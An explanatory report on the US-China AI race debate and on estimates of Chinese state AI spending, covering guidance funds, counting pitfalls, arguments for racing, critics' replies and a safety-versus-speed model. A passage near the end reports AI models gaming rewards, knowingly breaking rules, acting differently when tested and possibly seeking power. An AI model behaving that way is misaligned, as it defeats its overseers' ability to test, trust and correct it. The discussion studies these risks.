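# The United States, China and frontier AI: the race debate and estimates of Chinese public spending

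## The two AI industries and how the Chinese state funds AI

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many policymakers describe the rivalry between the two countries as a race. Others doubt that the two governments want the same thing, or that racing would be wise. Part of the disagreement is about how much Chinese government bodies spend on AI. Estimates differ widely, largely because many bodies pay for AI in several ways and analysts do not all count the same payments.

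### The companies and what they build

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current frontier models grew out of large language models. A developer first trains such a model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, code and images, then trains it further by rewarding correct and useful answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published in full in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026).

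Building a frontier model takes data, researchers who know how to keep a large training run from failing, and compute, the processing power that trains and runs the model. A training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes still more compute. All of this costs money. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first funding round, which closed in June 2026, The Information reported. By October it was raising at least another $12 billion, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

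Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models.

China has dozens of AI developers. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan are younger companies founded to build models. The big internet firms, including Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent, Baidu and TikTok's owner ByteDance, have their own model families, as do Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

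The leading American companies keep their best models' parameters private, while many Chinese developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, described Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open-weight model in the world by number of parameters.

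Gul regards having many AI developers as a strength for China, since the failure of one or two would not remove it from the frontier. However, companies that train similar models also divide a limited supply of chips among them. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the competition among them "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

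The rivalry took its present shape in less than a decade. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent in a day, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Berlin research institute MERICS. In late November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still ahead, and Gul writes that much of the commentary was about whether to measure their lead in weeks or months.

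Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that China's AI policy has moved in cycles between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on how leaders judged the country's technological position and its economy.

### Who pays for AI in China

Chinese leaders leave most model-building to private companies. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, by RAND researchers DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), describes an intended division of labour in which state-owned enterprises keep the upstream, capital-heavy and security-sensitive industries, and private firms take the fast-moving ones, including AI. Officials steer the private firms with incentives, designations and political oversight.

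Private firms therefore pay for much of the work themselves. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can use profits from shopping, games and advertising. DeepSeek's founder, the hedge-fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, refused outside money for years before changing course, Fortune (2026) reported. Even a company that accepts no state investor gets help from the state, through lower taxes rather than payments. Since 2023 every qualifying firm has been able to deduct 200 percent of its research and development (R&D) costs from its taxable profit. A profitable firm that spends 100 yuan on R&D deducts 200, and at the standard tax rate of 25 percent the extra deduction saves it 25 yuan.

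**Central ministries** supply the direct research money. The finance ministry allots the funds, and the science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a grant-giving agency, use them to run programmes. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) sponsor investment funds. The government's science and technology budget for all fields was 0.9 percent of GDP in 2025. According to DiPippo and colleagues, the government financed only 17 percent of all Chinese R&D in 2023. But it funds most basic AI research, according to Luong's (2024) testimony to a US congressional commission. The state also backs its own AI laboratories, such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

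**Provinces and cities** compete for companies and people. Shenzhen offers top recruits from abroad one-time allowances of 1.6 million to 3 million yuan. Cities also buy into companies. In October 2026 state-backed investors in Hangzhou put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). But local governments relied heavily on selling land to property developers, and they have less to give away since that income collapsed after 2020. Cash subsidies to non-financial companies listed on China's stock markets, across all industries, fell from about 240 billion yuan in 2022 to about 182 billion in 2025, by DiPippo and colleagues' count. Officials increasingly buy shares and steer bank credit instead of handing out cash, a change that a vice-minister of science described in 2025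 as a shift from a "fiscal mindset" to a "financial mindset".

**State-owned enterprises and banks** have far more money than the science budget, but it is harder to say how much of it counts as AI spending. State banks lend to favoured industries, sometimes below market rates. State enterprises' purchases of every kind, including equipment and software, came to about 38 trillion yuan in 2022, compared with 3.5 trillion for government bodies. Some state enterprises also invest in companies. China Daily reported that China Mobile, the state telecoms operator, joined two state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai as a shareholder in Moonshot AI in 2026. Analysts may disagree about whether China Mobile is doing public spending or ordinary business when it buys servers for its own network with its customers' money.

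**The military** buys AI systems and pays for research from its own budget. The boundary between military and civilian spending is also blurred, because China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian and military bodies to share technology. MERICS describes Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research centre, as a builder of AI infrastructure for military-civil fusion. A computing cluster there may serve both civilian and military projects.

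### One yuan to a laboratory, another to a start-up

China's finance ministry assigns tax revenue to the science and technology budget, and some of it goes to the National Natural Science Foundation. The foundation might award a machine learning professor a grant under its Distinguished Young Scholars programme, typically worth about 4 million yuan over five years. The university receives the money, and the professor spends it on students, experiments and computing time. The state hopes to get published research and trained people in return. It acquires no shares and expects no repayment.

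State funding for applied work may come with stricter terms. Under a method that officials use for "key core technologies", the state publishes a list of bottlenecks, and qualified teams choose a task and sign commitments with deadlines before they receive any money. Either way, the money passes through few steps and does not return to the budget.

The Chinese state also funds AI through guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that buy stakes in companies, often through other funds, to advance industrial policy. China has used them since 2005 (Wei, Ang and Jia, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*). *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) explains how officials set one up. A government agency creates the fund, announces a target size, pays in part of that from its budget and looks for other investors to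 supply the rest. Those investors become limited partners, who contribute capital and share the gains or losses. A general partner, which may be a state company or a professional fund manager, chooses the investments.

Most guidance funds aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of their money from outside investors. Chinese officials call this money "social capital". Many of the contributors are state-owned enterprises and state banks, so it is not all private money.

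In 2025 the planning agency and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan. Wang traces how its money reaches start-ups. The finance ministry puts money into the national fund, which passes it to one of three regional funds, such as the one for the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai. The regional fund invests it in a smaller fund, typically run by a private venture capital manager, who uses it to buy shares in a start-up.

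Everyone who handles this yuan on its way to the start-up may attach a condition. Local officials, who usually change posts every three to five years, often require the company to bring some business back to their area. The venture capital manager will probably insist on a redemption clause, which more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain. This clause requires the start-up to buy the shares back with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for listing on the stock market. DiPippo and colleagues note that such terms turn equity into something close to a loan. The state may therefore get this yuan back, unlike the one it gave the professor, so an analyst who adds the two together is combining money invested with money given away.

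The national AI fund is financed through a different chain, with more layers of investors above the fund. The industry and finance ministries set it up in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Of that, 60 billion came from its only limited partner, the third phase of the "Big Fund", the state's investment fund for computer chips. The Big Fund's third phase has 19 large state backers, according to TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift*, and registered capital of 344 billion yuan, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). The 344 billion already includes the 60 billion invested in the AI fund, so adding the two figures counts 60 billion yuan twice.

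At the lower end, the AI fund often buys into companies directly. In September 2026 it agreed to invest 1.4 billion yuan (about $200 million) in Kling AI, the video-generation arm of the short-video company Kuaishou, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). Its stake in DeepSeek is smaller than headlines might suggest. In May 2026 Fortune reported that the Big Fund was leading DeepSeek's first round, and wrote in its summary that the cheque "came from the Chinese government". Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), which counts the AI fund's holdings from company registrations and press reports, puts the fund's stake at 0.28 percent, for about 980 million yuan. That is less than 2 percent of the money DeepSeek raised, though other state bodies may have invested too.

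State money now dominates Chinese venture capital partly because other investors left. Wang reports that deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20 percent in 2023, as tensions with the United States grew. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators tightened the rules on the wealth-management products that had supplied much of the domestic private money. By 2025, state-affiliated investors provided more than 90 percent of the committed capital that one data company tracked in China's private-equity market, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). That figure covers all industries, not just AI.

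### What counts as spending

Four terms recur in estimates of Chinese AI spending, and the same money can fall under more than one of them. Two describe what the money is spent on. R&D covers basic research, applied research and experimental development, but not purchases of finished equipment. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The other two describe the terms on which the government provides the money. With a subsidy, it gives money away or forgoes money that a company would otherwise owe. With an equity investment, it receives shares, which may later be worth more than it paid, or nothing. For example, a start-up can spend a city's entire equity investment on R&D.

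Estimates of state AI funding depend as much on when the money is counted as on its type. Committed money is what a government or investor has promised to a fund or programme, and disbursed money is what it has paid out. Guidance funds had commitments of more than 13 trillion yuan by 2025 and had invested roughly half of that. In October 2026 an industry ministry official said that the national AI fund had backed a number of good projects, but named no companies and gave no amounts. Sina traced about 5.4 billion yuan of the fund's investments 21 months after its creation, less than a tenth of its 60 billion. The real total may well be higher, since the fund publishes no list of its holdings. Still, counting the full 60 billion yuan as Chinese AI spending for 2025 would be a large overstatement.

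An invented case shows how quickly the figures separate. A start-up in a Chinese city is building a model that reads medical scans. In its first year:

- a central ministry gives it a research grant of 20 million yuan;
- the city pays 30 million yuan towards its rent and electricity;
- the city's guidance fund promises 300 million yuan for shares and pays the first 100 million;
- a city-owned company borrows 500 million yuan from a state bank and spends it on a data centre for the project.

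Four analysts could then report four different amounts of public AI spending.

| What the analyst counts | Sum (million yuan) | Reported "spending" |
|---|---|---|
| Government research grants | 20 | 20 million |
| Grants and subsidies from government budgets | 20 + 30 | 50 million |
| All public money that has reached the start-up | 20 + 30 + 100 | 150 million |
| All public money promised to the project or spent on it | 20 + 30 + 300 + 500 | 850 million |

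The largest figure is more than forty times the smallest, although the arithmetic behind each is correct. Analysts can also easily make mistakes. One who included both the bank's loan and the data centre would count the same 500 million yuan twice and arrive at 1.35 billion. If the start-up spends the guidance fund's 100 million on engineers' salaries, a survey of company research would probably record the sum as private R&D, although the money came from the city.

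## The case that the United States must win

US officials often describe AI as a race that their country must win. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning it "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) announcement of the plan. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, lawmakers from both parties supported keeping the American lead, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*.

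People who describe the rivalry as a race assume that one side will win and the other will lose, but they disagree about what counts as winning. According to the Action Plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its goal is therefore to make American chips, models and applications the world's default. This is a contest for market share, and a country that holds most of a market can lose it a decade later.

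Others define winning more drastically, as being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at almost all of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for getting there first in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* covers China.

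Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI suppliers the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of other customers'. The Commission's definition of AGI included the ability to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

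The case for racing to superintelligence has four parts. The first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage over the others. A small lead would grow, because AI speeds up AI research. An authoritarian government could use the technology to make its rule permanent. And a country that was well ahead could slow down for safety without losing its lead.

### What superintelligence would give its first owner

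Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, designing weapons day and night. He thinks they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how a technological gap affects a battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

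The coalition had already built its aircraft, guided bombs and sensors, though, and its crews had trained with them. A better AI model gives a country better designs, but the country still has to manufacture them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over that work, so the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. The effect depends on how long the lead lasts. If two economies start out equal and one grows 30 percent a year while the other grows 5 percent, the first is more than eight times larger after ten years. But if the second gets the same technology two years late and then grows just as fast, the first stays only about one and a half times larger. Aschenbrenner expects "complete dominance" from a couple of years' lead, but most of it would have to come from better weapons because the extra output would not be enough.

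In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) puts similar questions to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also decide wars.

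Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after a surprise attack does not need to match the enemy's other forces. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, stealthy drones the size of mice could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If AI improves fast enough, he adds, a lead of only months might be enough, perhaps through hacking alone.

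A disarming strike of this kind would have to work almost perfectly on the first attempt. If the attacker finds nine submarines out of ten, the tenth can still destroy cities. While the attacker built its sensors and interceptors, the defender would also have time to add warheads, spread them out, or prepare to launch them at the first sign of an attack. Aschenbrenner answers that so many superhuman scientists would find methods that nobody can yet name. That is a good reason to be less sure of deterrence, but it falls well short of showing that deterrence would fail.

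He also concedes, in a footnote, that a country about to fall irreversibly behind would have a big incentive to disable its rival's AI data centres before that happened. The period before anyone has won could therefore be the most dangerous, and a government that publicly races for dominance gives its rival more reason to strike.

The case for a large conventional advantage is stronger. Superhuman hacking and weapons design would matter in any war, even if neither side could safely attack the other's nuclear forces.

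### How a small lead could grow

According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence about a year after AGI because AGI would do AI research itself. In his column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) writes that if the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building them faster. But Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, argues in the column that a country behind in self-improving AI may never catch up, because its rival would use its better AI to build even better AI.

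This argument has gained force since 2024. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was perhaps only one to two years from building its next generation on its own. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. By December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described self-improving AI as central to the American debate over technology controls on China.

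The claim that a small lead becomes a large one can mean two things. Suppose AI takes over research in the leading country, and progress that used to take a year takes six months. The next year's worth takes three months, the one after that a month and a half, and the time keeps halving. A rival follows the same path three months behind.

| Months since the speed-up began | Leader's progress (years' worth at the old pace) | Rival's progress | Gap |
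|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 11.25 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

The gap in capability grows ninefold in less than a year, but the rival is still only three months behind and reaches the leader's final level in month 14.25. Brose's conclusion holds only if the leader does something in those three months that the rival cannot undo, or if the rival's research speeds up less than the leader's.

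A shortage of chips could have the second effect. AI systems doing research would need compute for their experiments, as human researchers do, so the country with more chips should get more out of the same AI. Amodei makes this case for the US export controls on advanced chips. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China is "several years behind" in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI probably falls within those years. This version of the argument is more convincing than Brose's because it explains why the rival would progress more slowly.

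Espionage could undo much of the advantage. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that Chinese spies could easily infiltrate them. He wrote that an insider could pass on the key ideas behind a model in a one-hour call. A thief who copied the parameters of an AI that does AI research would have the automated researcher itself. Some people argue that stolen ideas are little use without practical experience of large training runs. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese developers already have that experience.

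In June 2026, witnesses told a House committee that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese AI models that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This does not require breaking into a company's systems, because American companies sell access to their models' outputs.

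Proponents conclude that the laboratories need much better security. This would help, but if they are right about copying, every American advance also speeds up China, and racing harder widens the lead by less than it seems. A country also cannot overtake by copying alone, since it cannot steal a model that does not exist yet. Aschenbrenner replies that China could reach the frontier by theft and then outbuild the United States. In the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. A government willing to take fewer precautions might also use the stolen automated AI researcher more aggressively.

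### Superintelligence in an authoritarian state

Dictators have always depended on other people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and generals who can stage a coup. Aschenbrenner fears that AI would end this dependence, because robotic police and soldiers could obey one leader perfectly while AI systems watched every citizen for signs of dissent. A dictatorship with superintelligence might then be permanent, which no past dictatorship has been.

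He writes that he trusts democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their mistakes. He says his argument does not depend on American values being superior, and that he does not know what the right values are. A permanent dictatorship would lock in one answer. He also admits he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and points instead to its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong.

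However, the danger he describes comes from concentrated control, and an elected president or a company could also use obedient robots to escape the people who now restrain them. Amodei takes this seriously and, according to SiliconANGLE, supports civil-liberties laws against AI abuse within democracies and a very cautious approach to autonomous weapons. Michael Kuiken, a USCC commissioner, took a simpler view in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025): "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Most Americans would agree with him, but acting on that preference is safe only if American courts, elections and officers can still restrain whoever controls the AI.

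It is also unclear how an American victory would prevent permanent authoritarian rule in China. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might be able to police its population with the second-best AI in the world. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Aschenbrenner said the stakes included "whether the CCP survives". But once American victory was certain, he would offer China a deal that guaranteed "noninterference in their affairs" in return for accepting limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Such a deal would protect other countries from Chinese domination but leave the party in power at home.

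### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The last argument appeals to people who fear AI itself more than they fear China. Developers may need time to work out how to control superhuman systems, and a country with a narrow lead cannot spare that time. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might have to pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its compute to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If its rival carried on, a six-month pause would reduce a two-year lead to eighteen months, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

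By that measure, the United States had little lead to use up in late November 2026, when commentators were putting it at weeks or months. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore want a larger lead before using any of it, which is one reason its supporters often favour tighter export controls and better security at the laboratories.

The United States and China could instead agree to slow down together, but Aschenbrenner calls such a treaty "fanciful". He contrasts AI with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a government could win outright by secretly breaking the agreement. His objection is serious, but it depends on the claim that months would be decisive, which is among the least certain parts of his case. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as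 a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

Even a large lead would improve safety only if someone used it to slow down. Three American companies share the national lead, so if Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI and Google could pass it long before any Chinese company did. The government would have to make all three slow down, or take charge of the work. The USCC's proposal would give it some leverage, though Kuiken described the programme to Axios as contracts with AI companies, modelled on Apollo.

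Axios also asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken answered mainly that he would rather the US government had it. He added that there are "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation, and that he worried more about complacency as China surged ahead. Neither man said what would make the United States slow down.

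The administration was willing, at least on paper, to pay for safety research, but its Action Plan does not propose giving up any speed for it. The plan says that researchers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier systems, and it tells DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme on interpreting and controlling them, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It would also remove regulations that hinder AI and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

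In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI development, and for working with China to gain time for safety. People who want the United States to win the race were hostile to the proposal. Leavy (2026) answered with *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and praised President Trump for a series of posts that week about winning. Thiessen warned that Americans might "panic, hit the brakes" and lose. Others thought Amodei had been too hard on Beijing. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to The Straits Times, a policy adviser doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger".

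Proponents can fairly reply that a slowdown made no sense in September because the lead was still too small, but they seldom say how large it would have to be. Aschenbrenner's figure of two years is one of the few available, and a government afraid of falling behind could always find reasons to wait for a larger lead.

### Chinese state money as evidence

Claims about Chinese government spending support the case by suggesting that Beijing wants to win and by making it seem reasonable for Washington to spend more. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a 2024 newspaper article, quoted in Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*, that authoritarian governments would "spend enormous amounts of money to catch up and ultimately overtake us".

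The USCC was only slightly more specific in November 2024. In the introduction to its report, it accuses China of "massive subsidies to targeted industries" and names AI alongside chips, aviation, batteries and robotics, but it does not say how large the subsidies were or how much went to AI. A subsidy for a battery factory brings China no closer to AGI, so the claim does little to support the recommendation two pages later.

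By November 2026 American officials were making the argument in more detail. The House Homeland Security Committee described the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, "backed by state policy and capital", and devoted an annex to state support for Chinese AI developers. It compared the developers to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telecoms equipment American carriers bought for years before Congress paid billions to remove it. This is a serious worry about markets and security, and it fits the Action Plan's contest for market share much better than a race to superintelligence. A government that expected its AI to decide the fate of the world would be unlikely to encourage companies to give their best models away.

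The Commission has kept AI near the top of its agenda. Schriver is now its chair and Kuiken its vice chair, and the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's "bid to control the AI stack from wafer to weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report and its 30 recommendations focus on AI, chips and data security.

Kuiken's argument for the AGI programme did not depend on knowing what China spends. He told Axios that Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is a sensible reason to watch China closely and protect the laboratories, but a weaker one for a crash programme, which could persuade Beijing to start its own. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership grasped the importance of AGI, so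 even he did not think that China was already racing to build it.

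## The case against racing

Critics of the race make two claims that are often confused. They argue that the race to superintelligence is largely an American narrative, and that racing would be dangerous even if the race were real. Someone could accept either claim without the other, and the two lead to different policies. If China is not racing, the United States can avoid a race by not starting one. If both countries are racing, neither can easily stop alone, so stopping depends largely on whether they could agree to do it together.

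### Who tells the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the first claim in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The title refers to the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and plans to turn victory into lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

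American AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House's science office that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote to the same office about a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

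These companies gain if officials believe them, because officials who fear China have a reason to help AI developers and avoid regulating them. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies to earlier lobbies that knew more than the public did, stood to profit from confrontation, and exaggerated foreign threats, but accept that some of the people involved believe what they say. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in April 2026 in a paper with three co-authors, which describes technology companies as "power brokers" in the race.

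However, a company can profit from a claim that is also true. Counting the people who talk about a race shows where the story comes from, but a Chinese government with a secret programme would also keep quiet. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. He denies that China is racing to superintelligence, but China does compete for markets and prestige, given Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. Only evidence from China can settle whether it is racing to superintelligence.

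Rendall and colleagues add two signs that a full race has not begun. Neither country keeps its AI work as secret as nuclear weapons work was during the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The second sign has weakened since they wrote, because the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November 2026, including those on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

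### What the story does to American law

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks what people use the race to justify rather than whether it is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk regulators could achieve.

Abiri's main American example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a much larger bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. States have written many of the country's AI rules, so the ban would have removed existing protections without replacing them with federal ones. It never became law, but the Action Plan pursued a similar aim through federal AI funding in July 2025. Abiri also describes American pressure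 on allies to deregulate. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

Sacrificing regulation for a lead over China makes sense only if three things are true, and Abiri disputes all of them. First, the lead would have to last, but the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Second, regulation would have to slow developers down a lot, but Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. Third, the United States would have to be safer with a faster industry and fewer safeguards. Abiri thinks it would be more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to home-made biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody controls.

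The second of these answers is the weakest. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, which carmakers and factories have years to meet. An AI developer that waits three months for a safety review could lose most of its lead. The last answer is stronger, because many safeguards do not slow AI developers down. For example, Abiri wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. This screening would not delay training runs, so staying ahead of China does not require abolishing it.

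### Three dangers of a real race

Rendall and colleagues make the second claim, that racing is dangerous in itself. They name three risks.

The simplest argument against racing is that **the United States could lose**. At most one side can win a race to superintelligence, and the least careful competitor may be the fastest. Spies could make any advantage temporary, and an American crash programme could create the competitor it was meant to beat.

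Racing could also raise the risk of **war**. Faster weapons leave people less time to decide, which tempts governments to automate more of the decision. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep a human in charge of launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep that promise. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could partly automate retaliation, and a country that thought it was falling behind might want something similar.

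AI also makes it hard to know which country is stronger. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles and aircraft, and a military may not know that hackers have already compromised its systems. Two countries could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. Taiwan increases this risk because it is disputed territory and produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

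Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would attack just to stop its rival from reaching superintelligence, because both governments have nuclear weapons and may regard superintelligence as science fiction until very late. That disbelief would lower the risk of a preventive war, but it would also make governments less likely to prepare for the last danger.

One argument against racing is that developers could lose control of advanced AI. They can reward a model for good behaviour without knowing why it behaves that way, and it may learn to pursue the reward by means they never intended. As evidence that current systems knowingly break rules, Rendall and colleagues cite reports from August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave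 differently as a result. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them if it needed the same resources.

Nobody knows how likely power-seeking AI is to emerge. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of it emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more. Racing would probably raise the risk, however high it already is, because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

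A race also lets the least worried developer decide whether a dangerous system gets built, a problem that Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten developers each judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe to build, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 65 percent.

### How competition makes careful people careless

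Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the tradeoff between safety and speed in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper that Rendall and colleagues cite. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team builds the AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals that team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

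A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

The result has a short derivation for two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*.

- The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − *d*.
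- If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- Overtaking pays if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is greater than *d*/*e*.

So the leader can choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can take every precaution.

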